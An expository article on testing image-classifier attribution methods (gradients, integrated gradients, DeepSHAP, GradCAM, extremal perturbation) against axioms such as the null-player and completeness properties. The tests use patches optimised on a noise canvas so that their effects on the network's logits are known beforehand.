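# Testing attribution methods against axioms with inputs generated by the network being explained

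## Attribution methods and why they are hard to test

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributes to one output of a neural network. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and people display the scores as a heatmap over the picture, bright where the contribution is large. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, ran a method on a chemistry network and found that atoms with different neighbours got identical scores, which led them to a flaw in the network's architecture. They also ran it on a network that grades diabetic eye disease, where a retina specialist might look at the map before accepting a borderline grade.

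All of this assumes that the map is right, but different methods give different maps for the same network and input, and there is no known correct map to compare them with. Because the more obvious tests fail, one alternative is to build an input whose parts have a known effect on the output, by optimising its pixels, and then check whether a method reports that effect.

### What goes in and what comes out

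An attribution method takes a network with fixed weights, an input, and a choice of output, and returns one number for each element of the input. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) defines it formally as a function of these arguments. The choice of output matters because a classifier has one output for every class. In a photograph of a dog beside a cat, we would expect different pixels to drive the "dog" and "cat" outputs.

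Each output also comes in two forms. The network first computes a logit for each class, a raw score that can be any real number. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

where $S_c$ is the logit for class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes. The probability of "dog" rises when the dog logit rises, but it also rises when the other logits fall. For this reason Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with logits when they wanted to know what a network associates with one particular class. Suppose a few pixels do nothing except lower the cat logit. They contribute to the probability of "dog" and contribute nothing to its logit, so the two quantities call for different maps. From here on, "output" means the logit unless the text says otherwise.

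### Baselines and removal

A feature's contribution is always relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the feature's absence. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this to the way people assign blame to a cause by imagining what would have happened without it. For images, the baseline is often a completely black picture, and sometimes noise or a blurred copy of the image.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, leave the choice of reference input to the user, who should ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used an all-black image, since the background is black. For DNA sequences they used the background frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence. No reference is neutral. Khakzar (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Rethinking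 Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation*, points out that painting a black object black removes nothing, and that in pictures of flying birds the colour of the sky would represent absence better than black.

Once there is a baseline, the natural way to find out whether a feature matters is to remove it. Replace a group of pixels $p$ with baseline values, run the network again, and take the difference:

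$$\text{contribution of } p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ at the baseline})$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and observed how the classifier's output changed. Many later methods use the same idea, even when it isn't obvious from their formulas. The idea is appealing because it refers only to what the network does, and anyone can check it by running the network twice.

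Removal leaves open how large a feature should be. Removing a single pixel may change nothing while removing a whole ear changes a lot, and Khakzar notes that removing pixels and removing patches give significantly different maps. Removal also leaves open how to score redundant features. In an example from the thesis, a network recognises a Persian cat from either its ears or its whiskers. If the logit is 10 with ears, whiskers, or both, and 0 with neither, then removing only the ears or only the whiskers leaves it at 10. Both features therefore score zero, although the network is using at least one of them.

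The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, deals with this by removing a feature in every possible company. A coalition is a subset of the features that is present while the rest are at the baseline. If $v(S)$ is the output for coalition $S$ and there are $n$ features, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

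which is the average change that $i$ makes over all orders in which the features could arrive. In the cat example the ears add 10 if they come first and 0 if they come second, so they get 5, and so do the whiskers. The price is computing time. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ coalitions, and an image has thousands of pixels.

### The methods

The gradient is the oldest attribution method in common use for image classifiers. Simonyan and colleagues computed the derivative of the class logit with respect to every pixel, took the absolute value, and kept the largest value across the colour channels. The resulting map takes one backward pass to compute and marks the pixels where a tiny change would move the logit most.

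Guided backpropagation alters that backward pass. Most image networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) proposed blocking the backward signal at a ReLU whenever the signal is negative, as well as whenever the unit output zero. The resulting pictures are sharper, but they no longer show the gradient of anything the network computes.

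A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and this can mislead badly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, give the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Between the baseline $x=0$ and the input $x=1$ the output climbs from 0 to about 0.993. At $x=1$ the curve is nearly flat and the gradient is about 0.034, so the only feature there is looks almost irrelevant. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, repairs this by adding up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

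$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example it returns the full 0.993. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral. Because of the factor in front of the integral, a pixel that already equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, regardless of how the network uses it.

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on the input and on the baseline and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two. It then divides the change in the output among the units, working backwards layer by layer, so that the shares add up to the total change. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a slightly older related method, starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer by fixed rules until it reaches the pixels.

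DeepSHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values at roughly DeepLIFT's speed. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it by computing Shapley values for small components of the network, where they are easy to compute, and combining them through DeepLIFT's backward pass. Implementations usually average over several baselines, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes. The result is approximate because reading DeepLIFT's scores as Shapley values requires assuming that the input features are independent and that the network behaves linearly.

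GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of small grids. Each grid responds to some pattern and is still roughly aligned with positions in the picture. GradCAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the chosen logit with respect to it, adds the weighted grids together, and stretches the sum to the size of the image to make a coarse map. GradCAM++ uses weights that involve higher derivatives, and people also apply it to earlier layers to get finer maps. FullGrad uses information from all layers by combining the gradients with the contributions of the network's bias terms, which are the constants that each layer adds.

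The remaining two methods search for a region. The information bottleneck method (IBA) adds noise to the activations inside the network, adjusting the amount at each location to remove as much information as possible while preserving the prediction. Locations that must stay free of noise get high scores. Extremal perturbation looks for a mask of a fixed small area that keeps the chosen output as high as possible when everything outside the mask is removed.

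### One input, several answers

Attribution methods can disagree even on a simple function, with every calculation done correctly. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the baseline at $(0, 0)$ and the input at $(1, 3)$, so that the output goes from 0 to 1. Removing either variable returns the output to 0, so simple removal gives each variable 1, for a total of twice the actual change. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ the full 1 and $x_2$ nothing, because $x_1$ is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley value gives each a half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, discuss this case and call a preference between the last two results "somewhat subjective".

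Attribution methods disagree more on a real classifier. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) compare nine methods' maps for the same output of the same network, using a single image of two coloured patches on a background of noise. They designed the lower patch so that it should have no effect on that output. GradCAM, IBA and extremal perturbation gave it the least credit, while other methods gave it a good share. A user who had run only one of the nine could not have known whether it was among those that wrongly credited the patch.

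Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement of this kind is informative about the network only if the methods share their baseline, their way of removing features and the path they integrate along; otherwise it reflects those choices. This is clearly correct for the $\min$ function, but not every disagreement should be excused this way. If a patch makes no difference to an output in any coalition, simple removal and the Shapley value both give it zero, and it is hard to think of a sensible definition of "contribution" that would give it any other value.

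### Why boxes drawn by people do not settle it

The obvious way to test an attribution method is to compare its heatmaps with human judgment. Many image datasets include boxes that annotators drew around the objects, so researchers can measure how much of a heatmap falls inside the box, or check whether its brightest pixel does, which is called the pointing game. For some years, these comparisons were a standard way to show that a new method was better than older ones.

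A network may use different features than people do. Khakzar reports re-implementing a pneumonia classifier that performed nearly as well as a radiologist and finding that in many cases it relied on features that did not correspond to the disease. These might have been traces of the scanner or of how a hospital stored its files. An attribution method that correctly highlighted such a trace would score poorly because the trace lies outside the box around the disease, while a method that outlined any visible object, regardless of what the network used, would score well.

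Sundararajan and colleagues give a milder example, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf. Integrated gradients marks the butterfly and some of the leaf. This could well be correct, since butterflies sit on leaves and a network could learn to use that. But the evidence that this network used the leaf is the attribution map itself, and the map's accuracy is in question.

### Data, network or method

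Tests that don't rely on human judgment are circular in a similar way. The best known is deletion, which ranks the pixels by their scores, overwrites the top ones, and measures how far the network's output falls. A steep fall is supposed to mean that the method found the pixels that matter. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the output may fall only because the overwritten picture is unlike anything in the network's training data.

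They go on to a more general complaint. Every empirical test they could think of mixed up three possible sources of a bad result:

- the data, because altering an input produces strange images on which the network's output means little;
- the network, because it may have learned something odd, which a correct map would faithfully show;
- the method, which may credit features that the network did not use.

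Only a fault of the last kind is a reason to reject an attribution method, and a bad score is not enough to identify the kind of fault. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) illustrates part of this problem with a network that labels a picture "bird" and two possible heatmaps. If the heatmap looks sensible, either the network and the method are both sound, or both have gone wrong in a way that happens to look sensible. If the heatmap looks odd, one of them has failed, but the heatmap does not show which.

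Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that one should stop relying on tests and instead start from axioms, properties that any correct method must have, and prove that a method satisfies them. Such a proof does not depend on the data or the network. But Khakzar and colleagues point out that it covers only the method as written down, while people run approximations of it. Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for an image with thousands of pixels, so people use approximations such as DeepSHAP. The proof may not hold for these approximations, so they still have to be tested.

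Researchers have not settled how to test attribution methods. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications with metrics for explanations, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and found no agreed standard. Gevaert and colleagues compared metrics on eight datasets and concluded that different metrics seem to measure different properties, and that results on one dataset may not hold on another. Even closely related metrics can conflict. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites work in which deletion and insertion, which adds the top pixels instead of removing them, favoured different methods. In August 2026, *Does Explainability Transfer?* argued that papers use baselines and masking thresholds too inconsistently for anyone to reliably compare methods across papers.

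### Generating the input instead

All these tests start from an existing input and try to find out which parts of it mattered. A tester can instead make an input whose parts matter in a way decided beforehand. The tester fixes the network's weights, starts from an image of random noise (the canvas), and picks a block of pixels on it (the patch). An optimiser then adjusts the pixels in the patch until the network produces the output the tester wants, such as a high logit for "goldfish". The tester can run the network on this generated input with and without the patch, and the difference in output is the patch's effect, measured before any attribution method is applied.

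In 2022, Khakzar and colleagues tested attribution methods on inputs made by optimising pixels while keeping the network's weights fixed. Simonyan and colleagues had used this technique nine years earlier, building on previous work, to produce pictures of what a network responds to for a given class. Khakzar and colleagues used it to generate patches that met conditions taken from the axioms, such as having no effect on a chosen output, and then checked whether each method's map agreed. In the thesis, Khakzar presents this as one step beyond synthetic datasets, where researchers draw the images themselves (a red rectangle labelled "red rectangle", say) and train a network on them. The network might still learn only the rectangle's edges, or the colour near them. Generating the patch from the trained network removes the need to guess what it learned.

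This separates the three sources of error better than the older tests do. Mistakes by the network don't matter, because the test measures how a block of pixels changes the logit, not whether "goldfish" is a sensible label for it. The images are as unnatural as those that deletion produces, and probably more so, but the tester has measured the network's outputs on these exact images and doesn't have to assume how it should treat them. If an attribution disagrees with the measured effect, the method is therefore the most likely cause. The disagreement could also come from a difference in baselines, because the effect is measured relative to the canvas, while some methods compute contributions relative to a black image.

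## Choosing a property and working out what a correct method must report

To test an attribution method with generated inputs, the tester first chooses a property that a correct attribution should have, such as giving no credit to a patch that has no effect on the output. The tester must state the property exactly, because the statement becomes the optimiser's target and because two properties that sound the same can require different scores for the same patch.

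### The axioms

Let $f$ be the network's output for one class, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline, and $a_i$ the attribution of feature $i$.

Sundararajan and colleagues state two sensitivity axioms, one for features that affect the output and one for features that don't. The first, Sensitivity(a), applies when the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$ differ only in feature $i$. If $f(x) \neq f(x')$, then the attribution $a_i$ must not be zero.

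The gradient breaks this axiom. Their example is a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

With the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$ and is flat after that. The gradient at $x=2$ is therefore zero, and the network's only feature gets an attribution of zero. (The gradient of $1 - e^{-5x}$ in the previous section was misleadingly small, but it wasn't zero, so it did not break the axiom.) Guided backpropagation also fails, because it stops the backward signal at a ReLU whose output is zero. Integrated gradients passes because the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half, which gives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$.

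Sensitivity(b), which many papers call "dummy", requires that $a_i = 0$ if $f$ does not depend on feature $i$. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) defines "does not depend" to mean that changing feature $i$ alone never changes the output, whatever values the other features take. This includes values that form images nobody would ever show the network.

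Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the whole change in the output:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

This gives the scores a unit, so a patch that scores 3 accounts for 3 of the logits by which the output rose. Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a stronger form of Sensitivity(a), reasoning that if only one feature changed, the whole difference must go to it. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this does not follow in general. The implication holds for integrated gradients because that method gives zero to any feature that equals its baseline value. A method that always gave the entire difference to the top-left pixel would satisfy completeness but break Sensitivity(a) whenever the one pixel that changed was somewhere else. Sarpong and Commey still list the implication without this restriction.

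Linearity concerns weighted sums of functions. If $h = \alpha f + \beta g$, then

$$a_i(h) = \alpha\, a_i(f) + \beta\, a_i(g)$$

A classifier's dog and cat logits are both functions of the same image, so the map for "dog logit minus cat logit" must equal the dog map minus the cat map. The plain gradient satisfies this requirement, but the older version of the gradient map, which takes the absolute value at each pixel, does not.

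Features $i$ and $j$ are symmetric if swapping them never changes $f$, as with $x_1$ and $x_2$ in a function of $x_1 + x_2$. If they also have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, symmetry requires $a_i = a_j$.

The Shapley value has its own versions of these axioms, which refer to the coalition values $v(S)$ instead of to $f$. Completeness becomes "efficiency". Symmetry requires equal credit for two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. The null-player axiom is the one that matters most here:

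$$\text{if } v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S) \text{ for every coalition } S \text{ without } i, \text{ then } \phi_i = 0$$

Papers use the names of these properties inconsistently. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) explains that in game theory, a dummy player adds the same amount to every coalition, and a null player is the special case where that amount is zero. Machine-learning papers often use "dummy" to mean the null player, and also to mean Sensitivity(b).

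### Null players and dummies

Sensitivity(b) and the null-player axiom cover different cases, though they sound like the same requirement. Sensitivity(b) applies to dummy features, and showing that a feature is a dummy requires knowing how $f$ behaves on all images. But four images are enough to show that one of two patches is a null player: the canvas, each patch alone, and both together.

A tester who can only adjust the input has to work with null players. A trained image classifier $f$ probably depends at least slightly on every pixel, and changing the input can't alter that, because the dependence is a property of the network. But an optimiser can look for a patch that makes no difference on those four images.

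The two axioms can then disagree. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1 x_2 (1 - x_2)$$

with the baseline at $(0,0)$ and the input at $(1,1)$. The output is 0 at $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and 1 at $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Switching $x_2$ between 0 and 1 never changes anything, so $x_2$ is a null player and its Shapley value is zero. At values in between, such as $x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$, it does affect the output, and the path that integrated gradients follows runs through those values:

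$$\text{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 t\,(1 - 2t)\,dt = -\tfrac{1}{6}$$

Integrated gradients therefore gives $x_2$ a score of $-\tfrac{1}{6}$ and $x_1$ a score of $\tfrac{7}{6}$. This breaks none of the method's own axioms, because $f$ depends on $x_2$ and so Sensitivity(b) does not apply. The score for $x_2$ still looks wrong to anyone who thinks of contribution as the effect of removing an input, but that is an objection to how the method defines contribution. An exact Shapley method that gave $x_2$ a nonzero score, by contrast, would break an axiom it is supposed to satisfy.

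It also matters how $v$ fills in the absent features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) analyses a version of the Shapley value that averages the output over all data points that match the input on the present features. In one example, the function is $y^2$, which doesn't depend on $x$. The average output is about 2.5, but $x = 5$ occurs only together with $y = 5$, in one very rare case, so fixing $x = 5$ raises the average to 25. At the input $(5,5)$, the two variables split the increase of 22.5 equally, and $x$ gets 11.25. This violates Sensitivity(b) but not the null-player axiom, because $x$ is not a null player in this $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem with a linear model of diabetes, where seven of the ten variables had no influence on the prediction but got non-zero scores.

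A test with generated patches avoids this problem because the canvas replaces any absent patch, and $v$ is the network's output on the resulting image.

### Why test what someone has already proved

DeepSHAP can lose the axioms that the exact Shapley value satisfies because, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) describes, it approximates Shapley values at each layer separately. Sundararajan and Najmi work out what this does to the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with the baseline at zero and all three inputs at 1. The three variables are interchangeable, so the Shapley value gives each of them $\tfrac{1}{3}$. Suppose, however, that the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then multiplies the result by $x_3$. Going backwards, the layer-by-layer method gives $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to $x_3$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to the intermediate product, which it then splits into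 $\tfrac{1}{4}$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac{1}{4}$ for $x_2$. This breaks symmetry. (It also breaks implementation invariance, since a different order of multiplication would favour a different variable.)

The scores still add up to 1. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) enforce efficiency at every layer of their extended version of DeepSHAP, so the total is right even where the division is wrong, and a tester who checked only the total would miss the error. Sarpong and Commey's table of methods and axioms marks DeepSHAP as satisfying symmetry, which the product example contradicts, though they warn that software may differ from the formulas they assessed. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the loss of the axioms under approximation as "the greatest unresolved issue in the applications of the Shapley value",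 because most papers that use the Shapley value justify it by those axioms.

Integrated gradients has a milder form of the problem. Completeness is proved for the integral, but in practice the method uses a sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues found usually comes within 5% of the integral. They advise developers to check the total of the attributions and add steps if it is off. Some newer methods have weaker guarantees. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) derives only approximate completeness, which requires steps small enough for a first-order approximation to hold. Testing such a property requires deciding in advance how large an error to tolerate.

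A proof can also depend on a condition that somebody overlooked. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, linearity, Sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance together. They based this on a theorem about sharing the cost of a joint project, which assumes that asking for more never lowers the total cost. A logit, however, can fall when a pixel gets brighter. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim, read as in the original theorem, is false for functions that can fall as well as rise. The proof that integrated gradients satisfies its axioms still holds, but the gap in the argument about path methods went unnoticed for years.

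For other methods, we may be able to prove little. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) define extremal perturbation precisely, but they find the mask by running 1,600 steps of gradient descent, starting from a mask that preserves the whole image. I doubt anyone could prove much about which mask this produces for a particular image and network, so the practical way to find out is to run the method on inputs with a known answer.

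### Class sensitivity and saturation

Khakzar and colleagues test the null-player axiom and two other properties that they call desirable but do not present as axioms. One of these, class sensitivity, means that if different features drive two outputs, the explanations of those outputs should differ. Fong and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some backpropagation methods produce the same map whichever output they are used to explain. Identical maps are not always a mistake, because the same fur may well drive both "wolf" and "husky" in a photograph, and nobody knows in advance whether it does. Generated patches help because the tester can arrange for the two outputs to depend on different features.

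The other property is equal credit under saturation. Suppose the canvas gives an output of 0, and patch $p$ alone, patch $q$ alone, and both together all give $c$. As with the Persian cat's ears and whiskers in the previous section, removing one patch at a time credits each with $c - c = 0$, while the Shapley value gives each $\tfrac{c}{2}$.

Extremal perturbation, in the form that Fong and colleagues mostly use, looks for the smallest area whose preservation keeps the output at its original level. If each patch covers 5% of the image, preserving one is enough, and preserving both uses 10% unnecessarily. The objective therefore favors putting everything on one patch and nothing on the other, and tiny differences between the patches may determine which one. The method might also keep a part of each, as Khakzar and colleagues note, if that is enough to hold the output at $c$. Fong and colleagues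 also describe a "deletion" form, which looks for the region whose removal lowers the output most. Under saturation, that form would have to cover both patches, because deleting only one doesn't lower the output. The two forms would then give results that look opposite but are both correct, since one finds what is sufficient to keep the output and the other finds what must be removed to lower it.

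Integrated gradients has no fixed answer in this case, because the four outputs do not determine the function between those points. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate saturation with a small network that in effect computes $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ for non-negative inputs. At $(1,1)$, with the baseline at $(0,0)$, the gradient is zero for both inputs, while integrated gradients gives each of them $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The function $\max(x_1, x_2^2)$ has the same four outputs, since it equals 1 when either input or both are 1. But $x_1$ is larger than $x_2^2$ everywhere between the endpoints of the path, so integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. The symmetry axiom allows this because swapping the two variables changes the function.

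Only some methods, therefore, have to give equal credit. Two saturating patches add the same amount to every coalition, so the Shapley version of symmetry requires any method presented as computing Shapley values to score them equally. A method built to find a small sufficient region should, by definition, score them unequally.

### The four designs

Khakzar and colleagues turn these properties into four kinds of generated image. The table gives the conditions and expected answer for each kind, where $p$ and $q$ are the patches and A and B are two of the network's outputs. Each patch counts as a single feature, although most methods score its pixels individually.

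| Design | What the tester fixes | What a correct method should report | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null patch | $p$ raises A and $q$ raises B. Adding $q$ leaves A unchanged, with or without $p$. | For A: credit on $p$, zero on $q$. | Null-player axiom |
| One patch, two outputs | $p$ raises A and leaves B unchanged. | For A: credit on $p$. For B: zero on $p$. | Class sensitivity. The two halves also follow from Sensitivity(a) and the null-player axiom. |
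| Two patches, two outputs | $p$ raises A and $q$ raises B. Removing $q$ leaves A unchanged while $p$ is present. Removing $p$ leaves B unchanged while $q$ is present. | For A: most of the credit on $p$. For B: most of it on $q$. | Class sensitivity |
| Two saturating patches | $p$ alone, $q$ alone and both together give the same value of A. | Equal credit, if the method divides up the output. A smallest-region method may credit only one patch. | Desirable in general; follows from symmetry for the Shapley value |

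In the null-patch design, $q$ has to raise some other output, so that the network clearly responds to it but not in the output under study. Without this condition, the optimiser could meet the others by leaving $q$ as plain noise, and an attribution method would be unlikely to make a mistake.

The design with two patches and two outputs requires that removing $p$ leaves B unchanged while $q$ is present, but it does not constrain how $p$ affects B when $p$ is alone on the canvas. If, for example, B is 0 on the empty canvas, 10 with $q$ alone, and 10 with both, the correct attribution still depends on the value of B with $p$ alone. If that value is 0, the Shapley values for B are 10 for $q$ and 0 for $p$. If it is 4, they are 8 and 2. If it is 10, they are 5 each, and this is a case of saturation. This is presumably why Khakzar and colleagues call $q$ only the "dominantly" contributing feature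 for B. A method that gives $p$ some credit may be right, and the tester can find out how much to expect by running the network once more, on the image with $p$ alone.

Using any one of the designs alone is risky. A method that spreads its scores evenly over the whole picture gives equal credit to two saturating patches, so it passes that test for a bad reason, but it would fail the null-patch test.

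### Refuting and confirming

An axiom is a claim about every function and every input, so one valid counterexample refutes the claim that a method satisfies it, even if the counterexample is a strange image of noise and coloured patches. No number of passed tests can prove that the method satisfies the axiom.

A useless method can pass a test on thousands of inputs. For example, a method that gives zero to every pixel of every image never credits a null patch, and it also satisfies linearity, symmetry and Sensitivity(b). It fails Sensitivity(a) and completeness, so to learn anything from a pass on the null patch, a tester should also check that the active patch gets credit.

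Much depends on the word "valid". The method has to be one that is supposed to satisfy the axiom, which, as the example of $x_1 + x_1 x_2(1 - x_2)$ showed, is not obvious for integrated gradients and null players. It has to use the same baseline as the test. And the patch really has to be null, which an optimiser achieves only approximately. For the Shapley value, this last difficulty is easy to handle. With two patches there are only four coalitions, so four runs of the network give the exact value:

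$$\phi_q = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(q) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(p,q) - v(p)\bigr]$$

If the two differences in brackets are 0.1 and 0.3 logits instead of zero, the correct score for $q$ is 0.2, and a method that approximates Shapley values should report that. If it reports 5, the imperfect patch cannot explain the error. GradCAM's scores are not in logits, so for GradCAM the tester can only compare each patch's share of the credit.

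A single counterexample also does not show how often a method goes wrong or by how much, which may matter more to a user than whether the method satisfies the axiom. To estimate these, the tester has to average over many generated inputs, and the result then depends on which inputs the optimiser tends to produce.

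## Generating the inputs and checking that they do what was asked

After the tester chooses a design, an optimiser has to find patches that meet the design's conditions. It will meet them only approximately, so the tester has to measure how far each finished image is from meeting them and decide whether it is close enough to use.

### The procedure

An example design has two patches, $p$ for output A and $q$ for output B. The procedure below comes from Khakzar and colleagues, with one measurement added at the end.

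1. Choose a network and freeze its weights. They used a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.
2. Make the canvas by filling every pixel with random noise from a normal distribution.
3. Pick the outputs A and B at random, and choose positions where the two patches do not overlap.
4. Optimise each patch for its own class alone. At every step, compute how the output would change with each pixel in the patch, and move the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. The pixels outside the patch stay as they are.
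5. Add penalties that hold the other output constant in each coalition, and continue optimising.
6. At intervals, run the network with and without each patch. Stop when every output that should stay constant does so within a set tolerance.
7. Save the image, load it again, and measure the outputs for all four coalitions.

Step 4 comes before step 5 because an optimiser that starts from plain noise with the penalties switched on may get stuck there. A patch of noise on a canvas of noise already satisfies the penalties almost perfectly, since adding it hardly changes any output, and most changes that raise B also change A a little. If the optimiser starts from a patch that strongly raises B, it only has to remove the side effect on A.

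### The losses

Write $A(p,q)$ for output A with both patches on the canvas, $A(p)$ with only $p$, and $A(\varnothing)$ for the bare canvas, and likewise for B. Let $\ell_A(p)$ be the loss that makes $p$ raise A. It takes one of two forms:

$$\ell_A(p) = -A(p) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ell_A(p) = D\bigl(A(p),\, c\bigr)$$

Minimising the first maximises A. Minimising the second holds A at a constant $c$, with $D$ measuring the distance between them. Khakzar and colleagues use cross-entropy for $D$, a loss for probabilities. For a logit, the squared distance $(A(p)-c)^2$ is simpler.

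The null-patch design has two losses, and the optimiser minimises them side by side, changing only $p$ to reduce the first and only $q$ to reduce the second:

$$\min_p\; \ell_A(p)$$

$$\min_q\; \ell_B(q) + \bigl[A(p,q) - A(p)\bigr]^2 + \bigl[A(q) - A(\varnothing)\bigr]^2$$

The two squares cover the two coalitions that $q$ can join, the one containing $p$ and the empty one. Without the second square, $q$ could be a patch that raises A on the bare canvas but adds nothing once $p$ is there, which is redundant rather than null. The loss for $p$ does not depend on $q$, so a tester can also finish $p$ first and freeze it, which gives $q$ a fixed target.

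With one patch and two outputs, a single penalty is enough, because there are no other patches to form a coalition with:

$$\min_p\; \ell_A(p) + \bigl[B(p) - B(\varnothing)\bigr]^2$$

With two patches and two outputs, each patch must leave the other's output alone while the other patch is present:

$$\min_p\; \ell_A(p) + \bigl[B(p,q) - B(q)\bigr]^2$$

$$\min_q\; \ell_B(q) + \bigl[A(p,q) - A(p)\bigr]^2$$

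Here neither patch can be finished first, because every change to $p$ alters the values that $q$ is supposed to preserve.

For two saturating patches, both losses concern A:

$$\min_p\; \ell_A(p) + \bigl[A(p,q) - A(q)\bigr]^2$$

$$\min_q\; \ell_A(q) + \bigl[A(p,q) - A(p)\bigr]^2$$

Two patches that do nothing would satisfy the penalties, since all the outputs would then equal $A(\varnothing)$. The $\ell_A$ terms prevent this by holding $A(p)$ and $A(q)$ at the same constant $c$, and the penalties then push $A(p,q)$ to $c$ as well.

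### Maximising an output or fixing it

The saturation design needs a constant target for B. In the other designs the tester can choose between a constant target and a loss that rewards ever higher values of B. The constant is usually safer, because the other loss will push B up even when that violates the design's other conditions.

Suppose that every logit $q$ adds to B also adds 0.2 to A, and consider just one of the penalties. If $q$ raises B by $s$, the loss is

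$$-s + (0.2\,s)^2$$

which is smallest at $s = 12.5$. At that point A has moved by 2.5 logits, and the patch is far from null even though the optimiser has done its job perfectly. Multiplying the penalty by 100 cuts the error in A to 0.025, but it also cuts the rise in B to 0.125, so the patch does next to nothing. A real patch has thousands of pixels, and the optimiser can look for a combination that breaks the link between A and B. The pull towards a compromise remains, however, as long as the loss rewards raising B without limit. With a constant target, the loss reaches zero exactly when all the conditions hold, so a final loss well above zero is itself a warning.

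This difficulty is familiar in optimisation. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) notes that penalties do not guarantee that a constraint holds, and that their weights need ad hoc tuning. It adds that a satisfied constraint contributes no penalty and no gradient, so when constraints compete, progress on one can break another that was already satisfied. In the null-patch design, for instance, the optimiser might fix $A(p,q)$ by changing pixels in a way that also shifts $A(q)$.

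### Reweighting the terms

Khakzar and colleagues name the balance between the terms as the main difficulty of the optimisation. They handle it with hyperparameter tuning and with a scheme that changes the weights as the optimisation goes on. The scheme comes from Guo, Haque and colleagues, in *Dynamic Task Prioritization for Multitask Learning*, who trained one network on several tasks at once and wanted the harder tasks to get more weight. They gave each task a performance score $\bar\kappa$ between 0 and 1, such as its accuracy, and multiplied its loss by

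$$-(1-\bar\kappa)^{\gamma}\,\log \bar\kappa$$

where $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight falls off. With $\gamma = 1$, a task at 10% accuracy gets about 200 times the weight of a task at 90%.

In the patch version, the score for the term that raises an output is the softmax probability of the target class. For a penalty that compares two outputs $u$ and $w$, such as $A(p,q)$ and $A(p)$, the score is

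$$\kappa = \tanh\!\left(\frac{|u-w|}{\min(|u|,\,|w|)}\right)$$

Khakzar and colleagues smooth both kinds of score over time:

$$\hat\kappa_{t+1} = \alpha\,\kappa_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\kappa_t$$

They set $\alpha = 0.1$ and start each $\hat\kappa$ at 0.5. The average then takes about seven steps to move halfway to a new value, so brief fluctuations in an output don't change the weights sharply.

Anyone re-implementing this from the text should make each term's weight fall as the term is met. The appendix describes multiplying each term directly by its smoothed score. That works for the penalties, whose scores fall as they are met, but the class term's score is a probability that rises as the patch succeeds, so its weight would rise too. Guo's formula works for the class term but would give a penalty less weight the more badly the patch violated it. The released code is the place to check which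 weighting was used.

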